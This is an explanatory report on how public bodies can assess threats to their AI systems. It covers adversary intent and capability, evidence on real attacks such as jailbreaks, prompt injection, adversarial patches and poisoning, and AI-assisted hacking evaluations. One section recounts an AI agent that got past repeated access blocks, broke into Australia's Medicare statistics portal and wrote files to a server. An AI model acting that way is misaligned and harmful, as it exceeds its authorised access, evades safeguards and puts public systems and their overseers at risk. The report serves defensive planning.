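RAND's levels describe operations, whereas NIST rates adversaries. The difference matters because a state that can mount an OC5 operation will rarely do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of priorities. A small council is unlikely to be a target of either, though the same state might still include it in a low-effort, untargeted search for unpatched servers. NIST's ratings for intent and targeting therefore help a body estimate how much of an adversary's capability it is likely to face.

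Insiders fit the combined scale badly. RAND places them in OC3 because protecting against them costs about as much as protecting against a criminal group. They may have far less skill and money than such a group, but they already have access. A public body should therefore record an insider's access separately from their skill, so that it doesn't overlook a records clerk who could poison a fraud model.

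An adversary with a low rating may still do a lot of damage. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even an OC1 attacker could exploit defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and staff who are easy to deceive. The levels are also a poor guide to AI-specific attacks, since most of the experts RAND interviewed agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible these attacks were. Typing a jailbreak into a public chatbot requires less than OC1 capability, while planting a backdoor in a large supplier's model could require OC4 or more.

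### A grid of intent against capability

A public body deciding whether to buy special protection for its AI can reduce the ratings to two questions. Does the adversary want something it would try to get by attacking the AI? Could it carry out an AI-specific attack that would work on this body's systems? These questions are narrower than whether an adversary is hostile or skilled, since a ransomware gang may be both and still have no interest in attacking a chatbot.

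The grid below applies the questions to five groups and three imaginary bodies:

- **A small council** has a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections and an office assistant that drafts letters. Staff decide all claims and payments.
- **A benefits agency** uses a fraud model to choose which claims to check, and a language model to read the documents that claimants upload.
- **A defence ministry** has an office assistant that searches internal files, and models that help analysts to interpret satellite images.

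Each group contains many kinds of people, so its position on the grid is based on the members most worth planning for. These positions are judgements, and a real public body would make its own.

| | Can attack the AI | Cannot attack the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants to attack the AI** | *Council:* hacktivists. *Benefits agency:* criminal groups, insiders. *Ministry:* states, insiders | *Benefits agency:* hacktivists, most fraudulent claimants. *Ministry:* hacktivists |
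| **No known wish to attack the AI** | *Council:* states, criminal groups, insiders. *Benefits agency:* states. *Ministry:* criminal groups | *Council:* fraudulent claimants. *Ministry:* fraudulent claimants |

The council has only one group in the top left cell, and that group would probably do little harm. Hacktivists, who attack computers to make a political point, might get the chatbot to say something offensive and publish a screenshot. The council could switch the chatbot off the same afternoon. Criminal groups are a much greater danger to the council, but they would want its payroll and files, and would use stolen passwords or ransomware to get them. The grid therefore needs a separate estimate of harm beside it.

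The benefits agency's AI influences who gets paid, which gives people a financial reason to attack it. A criminal group that files hundreds of false claims can vary them, note which ones succeed and spread the effort of learning over many payments. A person with a single claim gets one result, weeks later, and may never find out whether a model played any part. Most fraudulent claimants therefore belong in the top right cell. They could move left quickly if someone sold them a document with hidden instructions that worked on the agency's language model. Insiders are already on the left, because a clerk who records the outcomes of fraud checks can be bribed to falsify them.

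Foreign states have the strongest reason to attack the ministry's AI. A state might want to hide vehicles from the image models or use the office assistant to find secret files. It could also recruit an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and placing job candidates among intelligence services' methods. Hacktivists may dislike the ministry just as much, but they cannot reach its internal models. People who cheat on military pensions or expenses would have a model to attack only if the ministry started using one to approve payments.

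### The evidence of intent

The evidence for these placements is uneven, and much of it concerns organisations other than public bodies.

**States.** Both RAND reports treat states as likely thieves of valuable AI technology, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe access to new techniques as a source of advantage in competition between great powers. But both reports are about theft from AI developers, and a state that wants to copy a leading company's model may not want to corrupt a benefits agency's. NCSC-IE's guide describes a state-sponsored group tampering with a diagnostic tool, but the example is hypothetical. The ministry's placement therefore rests on what a hostile state would gain and on the long history of states spying on each other's armed forces.

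There is some direct evidence that **criminal groups** are interested in attacking AI agents. Underhill reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection, though this does not show that they have singled out public bodies. The attackers who exploited the Ray framework in 2024 also targeted computers used for AI, but with conventional methods.

**Hacktivists.** The evidence that hacktivists would attack a public body's AI is indirect at best. The Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay to be offensive wanted to make a chatbot misbehave, as did some of the people behind the 508 jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat. Nothing connects either group to a political cause, so their behaviour shows how easily hacktivists could do the same more than whether they intend to.

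**Fraudulent claimants** certainly target public payment schemes. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reports 3,779 identified cases of fraud and non-compliance in 2024–25 in the scheme that pays for Medicare services. An AI model had helped to find only eight potential cases, worth an estimated $5.2 million. These figures include honest mistakes as well as fraud, and they do not show that anyone tried to deceive the model. Claimants also have little reason to learn how the model works when it catches so few people.

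The opportunity for such an attack is easier to establish. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* says the agency, which runs Medicare and welfare payments, uses automated tools to check the quality of documents that people upload and to sort scanned images. Those tools receive files from outsiders, some of whom may be dishonest. Whether a malicious file could achieve anything depends on the type of model and what it controls.

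**Insiders.** RAND's experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they were again discussing theft from AI companies. NCSC-IE's example of a grid employee who poisons consumption records is hypothetical. Insiders are in the top left cell for two of the bodies because they have the necessary access, and bribery and resentment are common motives for other workplace crimes.

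A lack of public evidence is less reassuring about some groups than others. Fraudsters leave false claims behind and hacktivists want publicity, but state groups hide, and RAND says most of the advanced ones go undiscovered for years. A ministry should therefore not treat the absence of reported attacks on its models as a sign that no state is interested.

### Capability without hostile intent

The bottom left cell contains those who could attack the AI but have no known wish to, such as friendly states, security researchers, the staff of AI companies, and criminals interested in other targets. A public body can give them low priority for most purposes. People with the skill to break into a government computer usually do not do so if they have nothing to gain, because they know that it is illegal and fear the consequences.

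A breach in Australia in June 2026 shows that this assumption can fail when an AI agent has the skill. Its target was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page reports that the agent got past repeated access blocks and, according to officials,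 wrote files to an internal server.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had used the site's public reporting page to send commands to the server, without needing an account or password. It had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or login details, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

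The government did not know about the breach until September. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but waited almost another month to report it. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email nearly 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

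Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to.

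Nobody appears to have wanted this breach. An AI agent broke into a conventional system by a conventional method, and no other AI was involved. NIST, NSA and CISA would call the agent's action uninstructed. A planner at Services Australia who listed hostile groups in May 2026 would have had no reason to include OpenAI.

SP 800-30 has no obvious category either for an outside company's agent that breaks in while doing harmless research. It defines adversarial sources as people, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are individuals who make mistakes in their everyday work. The remaining categories cover equipment and software failures, and disasters such as floods. The agent's methods resemble an adversary's, but the break-in starts more like an accident.

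A public body can deal with this by adding outside AI agents to its list as a separate source. Rating their intent would be pointless. NIST rates accidents by their range of effects, from minimal to sweeping, and the same scale would suit agents. The body would also need to estimate the agents' capability, which that scale leaves out.

The case also shows that some security decisions should not depend on an assessment of intent. A flaw that lets any visitor run commands on a server needs fixing whoever the body's enemies are, because the next visitor may be an agent with no hostile intent. Assessing intent is still useful for deciding whether to pay for special protection for a fraud model or an office assistant, but such protection would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because the portal's weakness had nothing to do with AI.

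Australia's response tries to give AI companies a reason to keep their agents out. Ministers accepted the 18 recommendations of a government review, including one to consider creating a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The threat of prosecution might deter the people who run an agent. Information Age also reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly.

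### Should planners look at capability alone?

The Medicare breach adds to an older objection to planning around adversaries' intent, which is hidden and can change quickly. A government may gain a new enemy within hours of joining a war or imposing sanctions, and a loyal engineer may become disgruntled after a single meeting. Building a team of skilled attackers takes much longer, so capability seems a steadier basis for a plan.

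Attacks are also getting easier to mount as ready-made tools spread and AI makes many attackers more skilled. RAND adds that well-resourced states have already paid for much of their equipment and expertise, so one more attack costs them far less than starting from scratch would. On this view, a group that could attack a body's AI will eventually find a reason to, so the body should prepare now.

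Defences can change an adversary's intent. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries change their plans in response to the safeguards they see. If a benefits agency makes its staff accounts very hard to steal, a criminal group that had ignored the agency's fraud model may start to study it. A threat assessment that was accurate before the accounts were secured would no longer be accurate after the change.

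No public body has the resources to plan against every capability. Some states can mount OC5 operations, so a plan based on capability alone would have to prepare a small council for an attack by 1,000 experts with a billion dollars. For AI research at the two highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such measures to change how an organisation operates, and think some may be impossible without a government's help. These measures would be out of proportion for a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections.

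Adversaries' capability alone also doesn't distinguish one public body from another. The council, the benefits agency and the ministry could all be attacked by the most capable states and criminals, but those adversaries would gain more from attacking some of them than others. SP 800-30 lets an organisation drop a type of attack if it has identified no adversary able to carry it out, but this rules out few attacks when the adversaries include leading states.

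The objection is strongest against plans that rely on what adversaries have said or done so far. What they stand to gain is a better guide, and a public body can estimate this from its own systems: how much money the model controls, whose secrets the assistant can read, and who would benefit from a wrong answer. These facts usually change more slowly than an adversary's intentions, and the body often controls them. It can also use them to make rough estimates of the likelihood of attack when budgeting.

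The longer a defence takes to put in place, the more weight a public body should give to adversaries' capability rather than their intent. A council can switch off its chatbot in minutes, so it can wait for a sign of trouble. A ministry that needs secure buildings, vetted staff and trusted suppliers may have to start years ahead, before it has any evidence that a state is interested in its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise AI developers to plan now for slow measures that they may eventually need.

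### Signs that an adversary has moved

An assessment that relies on adversaries' intent needs regular updating. NIST advises organisations to choose which risk factors to monitor and how often, and to revise their ratings of capability, intent and targeting as these change. The table below lists signs a public body could look for. They follow from how the attacks work, and nobody has measured how reliably they predict an attack.

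| Observable sign | Possible move | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-identical claims that differ in one detail | A fraud group has begun to test the model | An adviser helps many people with the same form |
| Hidden text addressed to an AI in an uploaded document | A claimant or applicant now wants to influence the model | A template that the sender copied without noticing |
| Chatbot users stop asking for rude jokes and start asking for other people's records or the names of its tools | Curiosity has turned into an attempt to steal or disrupt | A security researcher who plans to report a flaw |
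| Phishing emails aimed at the few people who run the AI, or at its supplier | An adversary has moved from broad to narrow targeting | A criminal bought a list of technical staff |
| Someone sells or publishes a working attack on a product the body uses | Groups that had only the wish now have the means | The attack works only on an older version |
| A campaign group names the model as a cause of injustice | Hacktivists have acquired a reason to attack it | Lawful protest, which is far more common |
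| An employee opens training records or model files that their job does not require | An insider may be preparing to copy or alter them | A colleague asked for help |
| An automated visitor meets an access block and tries other routes | An AI agent is treating the block as an obstacle | A faulty program that repeats its requests |

The signs are more useful in combination. Hidden text in one CV may mean only that an applicant read a tip online, but the same wording in 40 benefit claims from different addresses suggests that somebody is distributing it. The agency should then assume that the group wants to attack its AI and has some of the skill to do so. An agency that sees only one sign can often respond with little effort, for example by having staff read the affected claims, without deciding what the sender intended.

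Some of these signs are in the body's own records, but a small organisation cannot find others itself. A council will not monitor criminal marketplaces or follow the plans of foreign states, so it has to rely on warnings from its national cyber security centre and its suppliers. It is important that somebody reads these warnings. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat unread for more than a day in an inbox that staff checked once daily.

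An adversary can also move to a different cell when the public body changes its AI. A fraudster has nothing to gain from a chatbot that only gives information, but may take an interest when it starts to handle applications. America.gov plans to make that change from 2027, so its managers know roughly when their assessment will go out of date and can revise it before the new functions open to the public.

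## How often do real attackers target AI systems?

Planners can check a threat assessment against what attackers have done so far. For AI systems, that record is short. The evidence is mostly laboratory experiments, a few surveys and a growing list of real cases, and these do not all support the same conclusion.

### Hiding a target from military AI

In 2022 RAND published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether laboratory attacks would also work in the field. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy who wants to hide a valuable object from the US military's AI. They tried evasion attacks on models that process photographs, radar images and speech.

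The researchers ran their first test entirely on a computer. They trained a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then calculated how each pixel affected the model's error (the gradient) and changed all the pixels slightly to increase that error. They repeated the attack with five levels of knowledge about the model.

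| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 63 points | 10% |
| The design only | 58 points | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker made the classifier nearly useless, since random guesses among ten categories would be right 10% of the time. That attacker had to collect pictures, guess the model's design, build a stand-in and alter pictures to fool it. The altered pictures then fooled the original model too. Keeping the model secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. The researchers suspect this attacker did so well partly because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are very uniform, which would make any stand-in resemble the original. They warn that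 results will differ for other models.

The same researchers concluded that using attacks of this kind to hide physical objects is infeasible in most cases. This is compatible with the classifier result because that test let the attacker change every pixel after the camera had taken the picture, which a real enemy could rarely do. To alter a military camera's images in this way, the enemy would first have to break into the network that carries them, and could then do more destructive things than alter pixels. An enemy outside the network has to change the object itself, with paint or stickers, and has no control over the camera's distance or angle.

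The researchers tested this by having a drone film a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches had colourful patterns designed to confuse three object-detection models, and the test assumed the attacker knew everything about those models. When the researchers added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet they could make a model detect the Jeep as two objects, but above that height the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

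Military aircraft film from much further away than 100 feet, so the researchers estimate that a working patch might have to be the size of a football field. They also calculate that a patch on a moving vehicle would have to work almost perfectly. At 30 frames a second, a patch that fooled the model in 99% of frames would still fail about every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that failures are independent, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so real failures would probably cluster, with longer gaps between them.

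The radar and audio tests gave the attacker little more encouragement:

- **Radar.** The researchers simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles. The detection model's score, a measure that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, fell from 57 to 32. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it recovered to 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could attract a human analyst's attention.
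- **Audio.** A model that identified speakers of Mandarin was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds noise that people cannot hear, reduced this to 70%. Adding ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated attack, whose inventors had designed it to fool transcription software.

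In the audio test, then, the crude methods beat the clever one.

The study is less informative about combining sensors, which the researchers recommend as a defence. A patch that fools a camera would not fool a radar, so an attacker would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They relied instead on the investigation of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, which did not involve an attack. An experimental Uber car with a camera, radar and laser sensors hit a pedestrian after its software reclassified her at least six times in under six seconds, discarding its record of her movement each time. The researchers conclude that several sensors can fail at once, so a simple majority vote between them may not be enough, and that the software should keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

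The study covered only attacks that hide things. It left out decoys, which make a model detect objects that are not there, and attacks through a compromised network. Its tests did not include data poisoning or language models.

A public body should be careful about applying this conclusion to its own services. The patches on the Jeep failed because of distance and camera angle, but neither protects a benefits agency that lets claimants upload documents. The claimant controls every pixel of the file, as the attacker did in the classifier test. However, the claimant usually cannot see the model's decision and has no reason to prefer this method to an ordinary forgery.

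### Why attackers prefer simpler methods

Researchers have looked for real attacks like those in the classifier test and found very few. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to the attacks that academics study. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradient calculations.

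They also obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to sort. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades. This is good evidence that old tricks still work against modern models, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. A successful evasion attack would make the model confidently label a page as safe, so the page would never reach the experts. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers write, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

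Their explanation is that an attacker uses whichever method achieves the goal with the fewest resources, and the model is only one part of the system that stands in the way. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block high-volume attacks, including those that send many test messages, and the sender does not immediately learn how a message was classified. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, two of the top three teams used only their knowledge of phishing. One needed 320 queries and the other 608.

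Academic researchers have mostly ignored these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's time.

Many companies also give outsiders less access than academic attacks require. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems about what outsiders could see or change.

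| Attack | Share of respondents whose systems gave the necessary access |
|---|---|
| Evasion with full access to the model | 4.1% |
| Planting a backdoor through the training data | 4.7% |
| Evasion without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Copying the model through queries | 35.3% |

Respondents most commonly said that their system accepted no queries from outsiders. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. Most published methods for copying a model need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but few respondents reported a limit in that range. Published poisoning attacks are also demanding. Of the 16 that the researchers compared, 13 alter between 10% and 30% of the training data.

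These figures show the opportunities for attack, not how often attacks happen. They are also self-reported, and people do not always know how much they have exposed. For example, nearly half of the respondents adapted models trained by someone else, so an attacker might reach them through the supplier without touching their data. Even so, the survey supports starting with the question of what an outsider can submit to a public body's AI system and what they can see. If outsiders can do neither, several of the attacks in the academic literature are impossible without a break-in.

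In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners directly about attacks, and 24 said that somebody or something had got round their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described an attack on the model itself. Three of these were evasion, though the two respondents who mentioned self-driving cars doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In one of the two poisoning cases, a supply-chain partner's employees delayed or sabotaged their work labelling training data because they feared that automation would replace them. The remaining 19 replies were vague or described ordinary problems such as data breaches, botnets and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on company computers.

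### What language models change

The surveys come from a time when an attack on a model usually required programming, statistics or inside access. For the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues deliberately excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. Prompt injection needs no gradient calculations and may work after only a few attempts in plain language.

The economic argument may therefore now lead to the opposite conclusion. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, they had good reason to ignore models that were hard to fool, but they have less reason to ignore an office assistant that reads incoming email and can search internal files. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report that experts at a 2022 workshop expected attacks to be most common where defeating a model would earn criminals money or give a state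 a strategic advantage. Language models were not the experts' main concern, but a model that can approve refunds or read ministerial papers fits their description.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) still found relatively few documented incidents in working AI systems compared with the size of the academic literature. The paper adds that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, but it cites work by Apruzzese and by Grosse from 2023 and 2024 for this, so it is not new evidence about attackers in 2026.

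### Demonstrations, flaws and attacks

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that organisations use to plan their defences, includes experiments, so it contains fewer real attacks than its length suggests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from ATLAS and points out that researchers staged some of the "real-world" ones without malice, and that in others the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

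EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, belongs with the demonstrations because it shows that an attack was possible, not that criminals or spies carried one out. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in 2025. Microsoft fixed it and said that it had not affected any customers.

Pustozerova and colleagues list three similar flaws with official vulnerability numbers. One is in GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers, and dates from 2025. The other two, called ShareLeak and Reprompt, have numbers from 2026. Defenders use these numbers to track a flaw and check that the supplier has fixed it, but researchers can obtain one even if no attack has taken place.

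Malicious outsiders have mostly attacked the software around the model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, consider this route often more practical than the mathematical attacks, if the attacker can get into the system. They describe more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files contained code that ran when somebody opened them. People were still finding such files there in early 2025.

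Smith and Ingram also describe a late 2022 attack on PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's components, and the standard installation program installed it instead of the real one. The malicious package then sent usernames, settings and files from the victims' computers to the attacker. The attack did not depend on how a model learns or handles input.

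| Case | What it establishes | Part attacked |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | A working demonstration; no known victims | The model, through text in an email |
| ShareLeak and Reprompt, 2026 | Published flaws; no attack established | The agent's data and context |
| GitHub Copilot flaw, 2025 | A published flaw; no attack established | The agent's tools |
| Flaw in Langflow, software for building AI services | Thousands of installations exposed | Software around the model |
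| Ray, 2024 | Attackers ran code and stole data | Software around the model |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face, 2024–25 | Somebody prepared attacks; the number of victims is unclear | The file that holds the model |
| False PyTorch package, 2022 | Theft of data from developers' computers | Software used to build models |
| Tay, 2016 | Users changed a chatbot's behaviour | The model, through what it learned |

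State involvement is harder to establish. NCSC-IE's AI case studies include a 2025 campaign by the Lazarus Group, which NCSC-IE describes as state-aligned. The group posed as recruiters and set programmers a test that required them to install malicious packages. AI developers were at risk because they use the same package libraries as other programmers. But nothing in the case study suggests that the group was targeting AI, and it relied on ordinary deception.

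### Cases in government

Few cases come from the public sector. NCSC-IE wrote its assessment for public bodies, but the victims in its case studies are companies, a charity and software developers. Its five scenarios involving public bodies, such as one about a tax authority with corrupted agents, are hypothetical. A real attack on a government agency would have been a more persuasive example, so the lack of one suggests that well-documented cases were hard to find.

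The best government figure comes from GOV.UK Chat's trials, which had 508 failed jailbreak attempts. These attempts show that members of the public will try to manipulate a government model as soon as they have access to one. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal does not count as an attack on AI because it targeted a conventional website.

Interviews from before chatbots became common give some idea of how government staff saw the risk. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) spoke to 28 organisations, including four in government, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threat and said of attacks on models, "This looks futuristic." Only six of the 28, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

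### Conventional incidents in public administration

There is far more evidence of conventional attacks on public bodies. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, analysed 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025 for its *Threat Landscape 2025*. Public administration was the most frequent target, with 38% of incidents (roughly 1,860). Verizon, an American telecommunications company, recorded 1,422 incidents in public administration worldwide in its 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. In 946 of them, about two thirds, the victim confirmed that data had reached someone without permission to see it.

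The two totals measure different things, so they should not be added together. About 77% of the incidents in ENISA's collection, across all sectors, were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. Hacktivists carried out most of these, and only about 2% of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service. Hacktivists also announce their attacks, which makes the attacks unusually easy to count. Verizon's collection contains more cases of data loss because it draws on investigations by its own staff and partner organisations.

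About 60% of the intrusions in ENISA's collection began with phishing, and about 21% began with unpatched or otherwise vulnerable software. These methods work just as well against an organisation that runs AI. A council that has just bought a chatbot is still much more likely to receive a phishing email than an image altered to fool an AI system.

### Why attacks on AI may go uncounted

An attack enters the statistics only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack on AI and reports it. Losses at each step multiply:

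published cases = attacks × share noticed × share recognised × share reported

If 200 attacks on AI systems succeeded in a year, and victims noticed 20% of them, recognised half of those as attacks on AI and reported a quarter of those, the public would hear of five. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that there could be many more attacks than the few publicly known cases.

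There is some evidence that the first share is low. NCSC-IE found that few Irish public bodies had any monitoring designed for AI. This finding rests partly on a survey that only 12 of the 77 people invited answered, though NCSC-IE also interviewed staff at several bodies. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues had already found that 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer lacked the right tools to secure their models, and that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on those models.

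Even an organisation that monitors its AI may mistake an attack for an error. If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy in tests held for the 15,000 questions it received before its official launch, about 1,500 answers contained some fault. Twenty answers corrupted by an attacker would be very hard to find among them. A conventional break-in more often leaves something that should not be there, such as a login from an unknown computer or a program that nobody installed.

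Ordinary faults can also look like attacks. One practitioner in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey described a model that got worse after a single family of malware came to dominate its training data. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Musser and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, wearing sunglasses makes face recognition less reliable, but the wearer may or may not intend this.

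Counts of attacks on AI systems can also miss attacks on the surrounding software because of how security teams record them. If a thief uses a stolen password to read a chatbot's stored conversations, the security team will probably record the incident as a stolen password. That record is accurate and leads to the right repair, but a researcher who later searches for attacks on AI-enabled systems will not find the case.

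Reporting rules have not yet filled these gaps. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that organisations had no practical standard for reporting AI security incidents, and proposed a classification to serve as one. Two years later, Pustozerova and colleagues found that there was still no such standard for AI agents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that there are no clear methods for detecting and attributing model theft, tampering or manipulated inputs.

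The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short if an attacker plants malicious material gradually, because the early entries could be gone before anyone becomes suspicious. The Act does not specify that logs must record an agent's tool use or changes to its memory, which investigators would need to reconstruct an injection.

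Some counts overstate how often attackers target AI systems. Pustozerova and colleagues show a rising number of incidents in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and a large share involve language models and agents. But the monitor covers every kind of harm, including accidents and harm caused by AI systems, so only some of the incidents concern security. The total may also be rising because more AI systems are in use or because journalists are more interested in them.

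### What a planner can take from the numbers

There is strong statistical evidence that public bodies suffer phishing, stolen passwords and attacks on unpatched software in large numbers, so a body that neglects these threats because it is worried about AI has its priorities wrong. Attackers have often used the same methods to reach AI-enabled systems, which is a further reason to invest in ordinary security.

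The rate of attacks per exposed AI system cannot be calculated, because neither the number of attacks nor the number of exposed systems is available. The ratio of known AI attacks to conventional attacks does not give the probability of an attack, because it ignores how many systems of each kind are in use. Public bodies have used email and databases for decades, and almost every employee has an account that somebody can attack, but AI agents that can change a record are far less common.

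Small samples cannot rule out a substantial risk either. Suppose that 12 randomly chosen public bodies all had perfect monitoring and none suffered an attack on its AI in a year. The true rate could still be as high as 22% a year at the usual 95% level of confidence, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance that all 12 escaped:

(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

With 300 such bodies and no attacks, the upper limit would fall to about 1%. Real monitoring is far from perfect, so a planner would need more bodies to reach the same conclusion.

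A public body can get better evidence about attacks on its own systems by checking them than from any published total. The Government Digital Service was able to count jailbreak attempts because it looked for them. A benefits agency could search a sample of uploaded documents for hidden instructions, or have staff recheck some of the claims that its fraud model passed. If these checks find nothing in several thousand cases, the agency has a reason to spend less on special protection for that system. It should respond to any attacks it does find without waiting for them to appear in national statistics.

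## How does attackers' use of AI change the threat to conventional systems?

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. For example, a criminal group that targets councils' payrolls rather than their chatbots will probably still do so, but with AI it may be able to try many more councils until it finds one it can get into.

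### Which steps get easier

A conventional attacker typically gets in by finding a software flaw or deceiving an employee. The attacker then collects passwords, moves from one computer to the next and takes or disrupts whatever they came for. AI helps with some of these steps more than others.

The clearest gains are in finding flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that specialises in measuring models' hacking skills, describes tests it ran with OpenAI. They included 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, flaws that the supplier does not yet know about. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker who could reach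 the server over a network run commands on it. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

Exploits for unknown browser flaws can cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, according to a commentary by RUSI, a British defence research institute. If AI makes them much cheaper, groups that could not afford them before may start using them. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* mentions that Google has already disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

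AI also helps attackers to deceive staff. A language model can write a fluent email in almost any language and tailor it to the recipient, so clumsy wording is no longer a reliable warning sign. Most of the intrusions that ENISA analysed began with phishing, so even a small rise in its success rate could matter. However, the tests of AI hacking described here concentrate on software and networks, and do not measure how much more often an AI-written email succeeds.

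Models are already good at moving through a network once they are inside it. In Irregular's short network exercises, the success rate rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. In longer operations, where the model had to plan and recover from its own failures, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

AI models have improved much less at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of the exercises in this skill and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%. The need to avoid detection therefore still limits attackers, at least against organisations that monitor their networks.

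### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

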